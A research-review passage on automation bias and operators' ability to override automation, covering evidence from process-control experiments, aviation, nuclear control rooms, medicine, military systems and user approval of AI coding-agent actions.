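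Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial to find significant benefits. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one institution finding a significant benefit on any given measure. Schechtman and colleagues suggest, more favourably to the programme, that the other institutions had trouble implementing it and keeping their advisers. Either way, the gain at Georgia State is weak evidence of what advisers' private knowledge would achieve elsewhere.

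The hotline study avoids some of these difficulties because the fault, not the workers, determined which scores were wrong. But the errors weren't random. A query that wrongly returns zero changes nothing when the true value is zero, so the affected families were those with more in their records. Workers may simply find such families easier to judge.

### A fixed weight for every forecast

Private information is valuable in some cases and worthless in others, so a person has to decide each time how far to depart from the algorithm. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) propose that people instead tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with much the same weights whether or not they have private information. As a result, they rely on the algorithm too much when their own information is valuable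 and too little when it is not.

Suppose a shop's algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. The manager knows that a competitor has just stopped selling the first, and correctly predicts 140. She has no extra information about the second and guesses 120, but sales turn out to be 100. If she averages her forecast with the algorithm's for each product, she gets 120 and 110, which are wrong by 20 and 10. She would have been exactly right if she had used her own forecast for the first product and the algorithm's for the second. If she gives her own forecast the same weight for both products, her errors add up to at least 20, whatever weight she chooses.

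Private information can thus make some overrides valuable without making people good at choosing when to override. The manager does better than the algorithm on the first product and worse on the second, and the size of her adjustment depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, whatever the reason for the gap. She makes an adjustment both times, so counting adjustments would not distinguish the helpful override from the harmful one.

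Firms traditionally ask people for a complete forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking them instead how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it does not use. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The adjustment includes only their errors about that information, while a complete forecast also includes their errors about things the algorithm already handles well.

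Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which factors the algorithm took into account helped them decide when to depart from it. Getting them to stop averaging their own estimate with the algorithm's, and to use their private information only to adjust the algorithm's figure, helped further. Both interventions make people consider what the algorithm is missing, which the radiologists apparently failed to do even though they knew that the AI saw only the X-ray. But the radiologists had a harder job, because their impression of an X-ray is hard to separate from the AI's, whereas a competitor's withdrawal is clearly separate from past sales data.

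Reminding people that an algorithm has blind spots may not be enough. In a 2023 study of what they call reflection on unobservables, Kenneth Holstein, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues prompted people to consider relevant facts that a model could not observe. The prompts changed how people combined those facts with the model's predictions but did not reliably make the results more accurate, and the effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject. People can be prompted to make an adjustment and still not know how large it should be.

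People also have to make the effort to find the relevant information. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with worse AI, mainly because of how the more experienced recruiters behaved.

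Dell'Acqua's study is a rare case in which worse automation led to better final decisions. Withholding information from the automation is worthwhile only if it has the same effect. But Dell'Acqua varied the AI's quality, not what the recruiters knew. The benefit seems to have come from the recruiters' effort, which an employer could try to encourage without making the AI worse.

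## Keeping operators able to intervene: practice and training with failures

An operator who realises that the automation is wrong still has to work out what is happening and respond. Both are harder for operators who rarely run the process themselves. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control that became one of the most cited in the field.

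### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the operators' work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, whether or not those tasks make a sensible job for a person. In practice, operators mostly watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that this skill deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Such an operator will also struggle to tell a plant fault from the effects of their own clumsy control. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal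 operation demands.

Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process. People gain this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to a sudden alarm does not have that time.

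Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot monitor effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in, as the officers of the Royal Majesty apparently did every hour. It is also odd to ask a person to check a computer's decisions when the computer was installed because it makes better ones.

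Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

Most of this is reasoning from a few studies, and parts of it are too strong. The students in the life-support plant opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings throughout two hours of correct diagnoses, although an alarm told them when to look. An operator also doesn't always have to be as capable as the computer to catch its mistakes. Any officer on the Royal Majesty could have discovered a 15-mile error by reading the Loran-C.

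Manual skill, knowledge of the process and knowledge of how the automation fails can also decline separately. An officer might steer well by hand without knowing that a GPS receiver can switch to dead reckoning, and practice at the wheel would not teach him that. Bainbridge also points out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. An operator who doesn't know this may take a steady reading as a sign that all is well.

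### Working without the automation again

At the end of their first life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aid away. Students who had used it for two hours had to diagnose and manage six faults by themselves, as they had at the start.

The students diagnosed faults faster than before and about as accurately. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended actions became considerably better at keeping the oxygen level within its target range, while those whose aid had carried out the actions became slightly worse. The difference was only just statistically significant.

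The students with the most help probably missed out on practice, since two hours is a short time to forget a skill. Diagnosis may have held up because the students kept practicing it by checking the aid's diagnoses. If so, operators who stop checking may gradually lose the knowledge they need to start again. Manzey and colleagues warn that their results may understate the problem, since such effects develop over months or years in real work.

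Lorenz and colleagues (2002) got a different result in an earlier experiment with nearly the same simulation. People whose aid acted automatically unless they vetoed it coped better with a breakdown than people whose aid only advised them. The automatic aid waited a fixed time before acting, and the operators seem to have used that time to check the diagnosis. Practice effects and differences in time pressure make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a high degree of automation need not harm people's skills if they keep working on the problem.

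Airline pilots have had much longer to lose their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly routine and abnormal situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

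This is some evidence against Bainbridge's claim about manual skill, at least for people who learned the skill thoroughly before relying on automation. The students had learned to control the life-support plant only a day or so before. The pilots' difficulties matter more for overriding, because a pilot who cannot recognise a failed instrument may not know there is anything to override.

Pilots' performance on these thinking tasks was related to how often their minds wandered from the flight while the automation was on. Following the flight mentally may preserve the skill, or some pilots may concentrate better than others. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who normally flew without automation, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from using automation.

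### Colonoscopy after routine use of AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a similar loss among doctors. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

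| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention and searched less carefully without it.

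But the study had no comparison centres that did not introduce AI, so anything else that changed over those months could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that such experienced doctors would lose their skill in three months. But Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote a commentary published with the study, thought the result should temper enthusiasm for adopting AI quickly.

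The last row of the table gives some support to Osmani. Doctors using AI also found adenomas less often (25.3 per cent) than doctors without it had before (28.4 per cent), and heavier workloads or a change in the patients would lower detection both with and without AI. However, the difference could easily be chance. Doctors who had become less careful might also have found fewer adenomas with AI if it did not fully make up for their inattention.

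Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any ability. Researchers could test this by having the doctors work without AI for several weeks. A quick recovery would suggest that they had only been searching less carefully.

### Training people with failures they will meet

Trainers can warn operators that the automation can fail or let them see it fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the two in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, using an earlier version of the life-support simulation and 24 participants. One group only received a warning, while the other also encountered wrong diagnoses in training. The second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But only five participants (21 per cent) went on to follow a wrong diagnosis, too few to show whether the training reduced commission errors.

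*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment that trained people with a different kind of failure. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For one group, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure the students learned of this. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave a wrong diagnosis. The table gives the results for the 23 students whose data the researchers used.

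| | Experienced missed faults in training | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute with no alarm | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission error at the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Omission error at the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Training greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the group without this training did almost as well, so they seem to have learned much the same thing from one failure during the work.

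The lesson did not carry over to diagnoses. Students in both groups opened only about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. The aid had already missed two faults in the session when it gave a wrong diagnosis, yet 74 per cent of all the students followed that diagnosis, with no difference between the groups.

Bahner and her co-authors describe a 2006 analysis by their group that found the same pattern in reverse. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the readings more often when there was no alarm. They conclude that operators judge each function of an aid separately. Doing so is partly sensible, because an unreliable alarm does not prove that the diagnoses are unreliable too, but it means that trainers have to demonstrate failures of every important function.

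In *Experience of automation failures in training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained participants with automation that was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults or missed them, and tested them a week later. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with automation that missed faults encountered a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned one weakness of the automation and assumed the rest was sound. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults. The differences in trust produced by training disappeared during the test.

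Failure training therefore most clearly affects checking and omission errors, and it helps mainly with the kind of failure that people have practised. That limits its use in preparing operators for failures nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge points out that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault. She recommends teaching general strategies, with practice on rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She also thinks it is inadequate to train operators to follow written procedures and then expect them to handle whatever the procedures leave out.

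The experiments did not test such a general strategy. A trainer could, for example, teach students to predict each reading from the diagnosis before opening it, whatever kind of fault they suspect. To find out whether this helps with unfamiliar failures, the trainer would have to test the students on a kind of failure that did not occur in training.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start of work

The best evidence that experiencing failures can reduce commission errors comes from the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. All 88 students used the version of the aid that carried out the repairs. For half of them, its first diagnosis of the session was wrong. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

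| Correct diagnoses before the final one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

The early failure also led students to check more. In the longer sessions, those who had seen it opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and they kept this up for two hours.

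A failure had much more effect than a success. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from one wrong one. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the final wrong one than students who had seen five. As the first group regained their trust in the aid, they did not go back to checking less, so a habit of checking may last after the suspicion that started it has faded.

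The effect on errors is less certain than the totals suggest. An exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives a probability of about 1 in 20 that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Nearly all of the difference also comes from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced an early failure made the error, as did two who had. There is therefore little evidence that the protection lasts for two hours, let alone for the years that may pass between failures on a ship. More thorough checking did last, but many students in the first experiment opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

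An independent replication would help, because the 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues describes the same 88 students and so does not add to the evidence. The early and final failures were also both wrong diagnoses, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that people fail to apply what they learn from one kind of failure to other kinds.

Students who experienced the early failure checked more completely, so it is plausible that the failure made them better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Only a comparison of how often each group rejected correct diagnoses could establish this.

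### Ten minutes of manual control

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried something similar in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. People did the same flight tasks as in the 1993 experiment for three 30-minute sessions, again with automation monitoring the engines.

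Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout. All groups detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the period of manual control, both groups that used it detected significantly more.

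The ten minutes of working with the gauges probably made people pay attention to them again and reminded them that malfunctions occur. They probably did not restore a lost skill, because people in the 1993 experiment had caught nearly all the failures when they had no other tasks, so they knew how to recognise them. The change of activity might also have helped by itself. The researchers could have tested this with a group that took a break, or one that handed over a different task for ten minutes.

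The experiment continued for only about 40 minutes after the task went back to the automation, so it does not show how often an operator would need to repeat the exercise during a shift. Giving the exercise only to people who monitor poorly would also be difficult outside the laboratory. Where real failures are rare, an employer cannot identify these people by counting the failures they catch and would need another measure, such as where they look.

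### Practice compared with withholding information

Practice and withholding information both give operators more to do, but practice in a simulator doesn't make the working automation less accurate. Practicing manual control during real work is riskier because the operator may perform worse than the machine, though a supervisor can schedule it for a quiet period. In the 1,000-mission example, withholding hazard data was worthwhile only if an unforeseen failure did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a hazard error. If practice produced even half the gain in alertness that withholding did, while the system kept the data, that threshold would rise to nine times.

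Bainbridge considered it a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators attentive, because they would stop trusting it. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Withholding information from the automation also makes it fail more often, but these failures have a known cause, so operators might learn to distrust the advice only when their own information matters.

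If operators learn to be that selective, they may be no better at catching unforeseen failures, contrary to the assumption in the 1,000-mission example. One reason to doubt that assumption is that the students who had experienced missed faults did not get better at catching wrong diagnoses. It might still hold to some extent, because a missing hazard and an unforeseen failure can both lead to a bad plan, and checking plans more carefully could reveal either.

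Practice does not give operators new evidence about the case in front of them. A pilot who has trained for both kinds of icing stall, for example, still cannot see the tail. Training may also wear off, and people in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Withholding information from the automation, by contrast, gives operators real cases to catch during ordinary work.

Airport security gives screeners regular practice without additional real failures. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the weapon was not real. A control room system could similarly make an occasional wrong recommendation and withdraw it before anyone's acceptance took effect. The withdrawal would have to work every time, and operators would have to treat every suspicious recommendation as real, even after learning that many are tests.

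## What carries over between domains

Practice with missed alarms did not prepare students for a wrong diagnosis in the same simulated plant, so a result from a student laboratory may well not hold in a cockpit or a hospital. Whether it does depends largely on how often the automation fails, how long the operator has to decide, how much effort a check takes, how independent the operator's evidence is, how expert the operator is, how soon the operator learns of mistakes, and whether the operator has authority to overrule the automation.

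The table compares five kinds of work on these conditions. The entries are rough judgements about typical work, and particular tasks can differ from them a good deal.

| Condition | Cockpit | Control room | Air defence | Clinic | AI agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Very low | Low | Hard to know before combat | A few per cent or more | Varies widely with the task |
| Time to decide | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to days | Usually no deadline, but many actions |
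| Cost of checking | Low if a second instrument exists | Low to moderate | High | Moderate, higher if it takes another test | Low for a short edit, high for a day's work |
| Independent evidence | Other instruments, the view outside | Other sensors, staff in the plant | Little beyond the same radar | The patient's history and examination | The user's wishes and unwritten facts |
| Expertise | High | High | Varies with training | High but uneven | Anything from expert to none |
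| Feedback | Fast | Fairly fast | Often too late | Slow and incomplete | Fast if tests exist, otherwise slow |
| Authority to overrule | Wide, with some firm limits | Wide, within procedures | Set by military orders | Usually full | Usually full, if the user sees the action in time |

In most of the experiments, the automation failed in between 5 and 40 per cent of cases. An airliner's autopilot fails far less often, so laboratory rejection rates are a poor guide to those in the cockpit. Fast feedback partly makes up for the rarity of failures, because a pilot whose aircraft starts to shake can reverse a response, while a radiologist may never learn that a faint shadow was cancer.

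The effort of checking seems to matter in medicine much as it did in the life-support plant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to corroborate.

Time pressure has a less obvious effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged from tissue images whether tumour cells made up more than 25 per cent of a sample, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice reversed their judgement in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and creating one in 38. The new mistakes occurred in about 7 per cent of assessments with or without time pressure, though estimates seemed to be further from the truth when people were hurried. The samples were too small for proper statistical tests. The 7 per cent is a share of all assessments, including those where the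 advice was right, so it greatly understates how often wrong advice misled people.

### Same slide, same mistake

Independence of evidence may be the most important of the seven conditions, as a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) illustrates. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120, and the final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of those cases.

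In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was also wrong. In the other 12, the AI's wrong diagnosis replaced a correct one, so the cases show much less automation bias than they first appear to.

Overall, the pathologists were right about 83 per cent of the time without the AI. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have been right unaided in about 99 of the 120 cases. But they were right unaided in at most 39: the 26 in which they finished with the correct diagnosis, the 12 in which they gave up a correct diagnosis, and one other. The pathologists and the AI examined the same tissue, and the same cases were hard for both.

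The pathologists still showed some bias, since they gave up at least 12 of those 39 correct diagnoses (about 31 per cent). But a remedy that only made them stick to their first judgement could have prevented at most 12 of the 93 errors. To avoid the other 81, they would have needed new information, such as another laboratory test. The exact proportions are uncertain because the 120 cases may come from a few difficult slides that several people read.

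A second machine can supply independent evidence too, if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested this in simulated air traffic control. Highlighting aircraft that might come into conflict could help people catch the failures of a more automated aid, as long as the highlighting stayed reliable. When the highlighting and the aid both failed, people detected fewer failures, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

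Expertise helps people judge advice, but not always enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

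In the 1998 flight study, more experienced pilots were reportedly more prone to omission errors. Experienced people have better evidence for judging a given piece of advice, but they may also have spent years watching the automation get things right. Expertise could therefore reduce commission errors while increasing omission errors.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Researchers have argued for years about whether laboratory results apply to licensed operators in a realistic control room. The argument began with a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They found that with more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse after it broke down. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

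Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by performance and by automation, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which can range from −1 to +1. It averaged +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a breakdown.

Six experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action, and their averages were +0.68 and −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues therefore advise keeping operators involved in choosing actions if a breakdown would be serious. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because, going by their table, only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the laboratory of Dietrich Manzey, one of Onnasch's co-authors.

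For this measure, a "breakdown" meant that the aid stopped working and people had to do its job by hand. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice separately, as a sign of lost situation awareness (knowledge of what the system is doing). Situation awareness had a correlation of only −0.29 with automation. The strongest part of the lumberjack effect is therefore about taking over when automation stops working, not about overriding automation that gives wrong advice.

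Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them worse at handling a failure or change their workload, and it improved their situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

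Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied in the same year with five objections:

1. A valve in the plant failed, while the automation that guided the crews through the procedure kept working.
2. The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what the readings were.
3. The operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them more out of touch with the process, as the lumberjack effect predicts.
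4. Eight crews in each order of conditions may have been too few to detect an effect.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is the most serious. An aid that works properly should help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation may help more. The experiment would have tested the lumberjack effect if the aid had skipped a step or recommended the wrong one. The second objection is also strong, because an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

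The fourth objection applies to much of this literature, including many of the experiments in the meta-analysis. The operators' ratings are a reason for further research, but people who feel out of touch do not necessarily perform worse. They may notice the feeling and compensate for it.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objections and kept their conclusion. Their conference slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describe further evidence from a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

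The slides also describe an earlier experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how participants handled failures. Judging from the published statistics, however, the experiment had only about six participants. They worked alone and were mostly engineers, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators.

The same table lists the studies with professionals or military personnel. Of those with an entry for performance after the automation broke down, none found that more automation worsened performance. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment has no such entry because its aid misled the pilots instead of shutting down. The table therefore leaves out their evidence that wrong commands do more harm than wrong status reports.

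The nuclear experiments give some reason to think that trained crews can handle plant faults while using highly automated procedures, but they do not show whether the same crews would reject a bad instruction from the procedure system. Researchers could test this by letting crews use the system for several weeks and then having it give one wrong step, which the crew could detect by calling a worker in the plant.

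### When the rules tell the pilot to obey

An operator with good evidence still needs the authority to act on it, but limiting that authority can be safer. The clearest example is in the cockpit.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If two aircraft are about to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and told the 757's crew to descend. The 757's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots kept following the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

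The Tupolev's pilots had information that their TCAS lacked, namely the controller's instruction. They overrode the automation because of that information, which was a fatal mistake. The controller did not know what the two TCAS units had commanded, so his instruction was weak evidence against their commands.

The two commands were also coordinated, so one crew's override could make the other crew's correct response wrong. A typical control-room recommendation does not carry this risk. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

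Pilots may depart from a command that would endanger the aircraft, and stall and ground-proximity warnings take priority over the system's commands. The rules therefore allow pilots to override the system for a few specific dangers it may not detect, but not on the kind of conflicting evidence that has proved unreliable. This is more precise than telling pilots to trust or distrust the system.

### Hard limits, soft limits and missile defence

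Aircraft manufacturers disagree about how much authority to leave with the pilot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the two largest. Airbus aircraft have "hard" limits, which normally stop the pilot from making inputs that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing aircraft have "soft" limits, which warn the pilot but let the pilot override them.

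A hard limit prevents both mistaken and justified overrides. It is the better choice if the mistaken ones would do more harm in total than the justified ones would prevent, which depends on how often pilots have a good reason to exceed the limit and how reliable the aircraft's data is.

Both designs have failed when the data was bad. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the airspeed readings of an Airbus over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the automatic stall protection dropped out, which gave the pilots much more authority when they were least able to use it. They then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, although a stall warning sounded.

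The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people after a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down. The crew of another flight with the same problem avoided a crash. The pilots on all three flights could override MCAS, but they lacked knowledge of it because Boeing had not properly explained the new software to them.

Kahn and colleagues think either philosophy can work if the design, training and procedures are consistent with it. They do not judge either to be safer, since both manufacturers have very good records.

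They find a similar contrast between two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify and engage targets automatically, and a person can halt an engagement in either. But Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because there is little time to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot operators trained largely through rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, even when the system could do it alone.

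In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed three coalition airmen in total. In some of them the system was only semi-automatic, and a person confirmed the wrong target. The operators had the authority to refuse, but they had little time and little evidence of their own, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

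The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft, in effect rejecting correct information in favour of a mistaken belief.

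A greater readiness to overrule the system might have saved the coalition aircraft, but it would not have saved the airliner. Distrust of a machine does not always make people cautious. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be faulty, but still requires crews to assume that an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come.

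These accidents show that people can misuse or disuse a system under either policy. They do not show which service makes fewer mistakes, because that comparison requires the number of correct engagements and correct refusals under similar conditions, and the two systems often face different threats.

### Doctors with wrong advice from a language model

Unlike older decision aids, language models can discuss almost any case and give fluent reasons for whatever they recommend. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that this makes automation bias more likely, but reports that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

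A 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of wrong advice on 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations were all correct, and for the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six. Average scores were 84.9 per cent with correct advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed set, a gap of about 14 points after statistical adjustment.

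If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases with wrong advice than with correct advice. Some of that difference is the loss of good help, and without a third group that had no AI, we can't tell whether wrong advice was worse than none. The course did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice. It may have reduced the effect, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

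Expertise also affects how much people benefit from correct advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, possible diagnoses from a language model improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. When the model's answers were biased, much of that gain disappeared. The people with the most to gain from the advice are probably also the least able to tell when it is wrong.

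Overall accuracy can improve even when automation leads to false reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in doctors who used a language-model assistant. Both also occurred in the student flight simulation.

Doctors sometimes underuse language models as well. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

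Most of these experiments used written cases, so the doctor had no information about the patient that the model couldn't also read. In a real clinic, the doctor also sees the patient and may notice that he is short of breath or evasive about his drinking. Experiments with written cases may therefore exaggerate how easily doctors accept wrong advice.

A trial in working clinics slightly supports this. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received material from PreA, a chatbot that had prepared the patient's visit. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these specialists' notes from those of specialists who did not receive the material, and the classifier did little better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

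The doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's conclusions wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors in its output, and a doctor who follows one wrong suggestion in 50 would hardly change the average note. The trial is therefore better evidence that doctors do not constantly defer to the chatbot than that they avoid occasional serious mistakes when using it.

### Approving the actions of an AI agent

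An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files, running programs and searching the web. Its user is a supervisor in Sheridan and Hennessy's strict sense, because the agent acts, observes the result and acts again. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI can automate all four stages at once, from gathering information to action, for untrained people in any field. They leave open whether effects found with trained operators and narrow tasks will persist, grow or change.

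Some early figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. By default the agent asks permission before many of its actions, and in 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. It also reported that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

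The 93 per cent alone is not a sign of automation bias because, like an override count, it does not measure whether users refused the right requests. To find out, someone would have to judge a sample of the requests independently, or add a few harmful ones that could not take effect.

Both trends among experienced users could arise if people stop checking each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. That could be a sensible use of time, since a permission request for a routine command contains little information, but it could also lead to omission errors when a mistake produces no such signs. The figures come from the agent's developer, and the experienced users are people who chose to keep using the agent, perhaps on tasks where it does well.

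Not all interruptions are overrides. In Anthropic's breakdown of why users interrupt, about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. This suggests that users still sometimes know things the agent does not.

How long the operator knows something the automation doesn't depends on the kind of knowledge. In Garber and colleagues' example, only the person knew the operating system, but a present-day agent could look it up. An agent with access to a company's files can also read the equivalent of the commander's messages in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. Once someone writes information down where the agent can search, the operator is no longer the only one with access to it, although the agent may fail to look for it or misread it.

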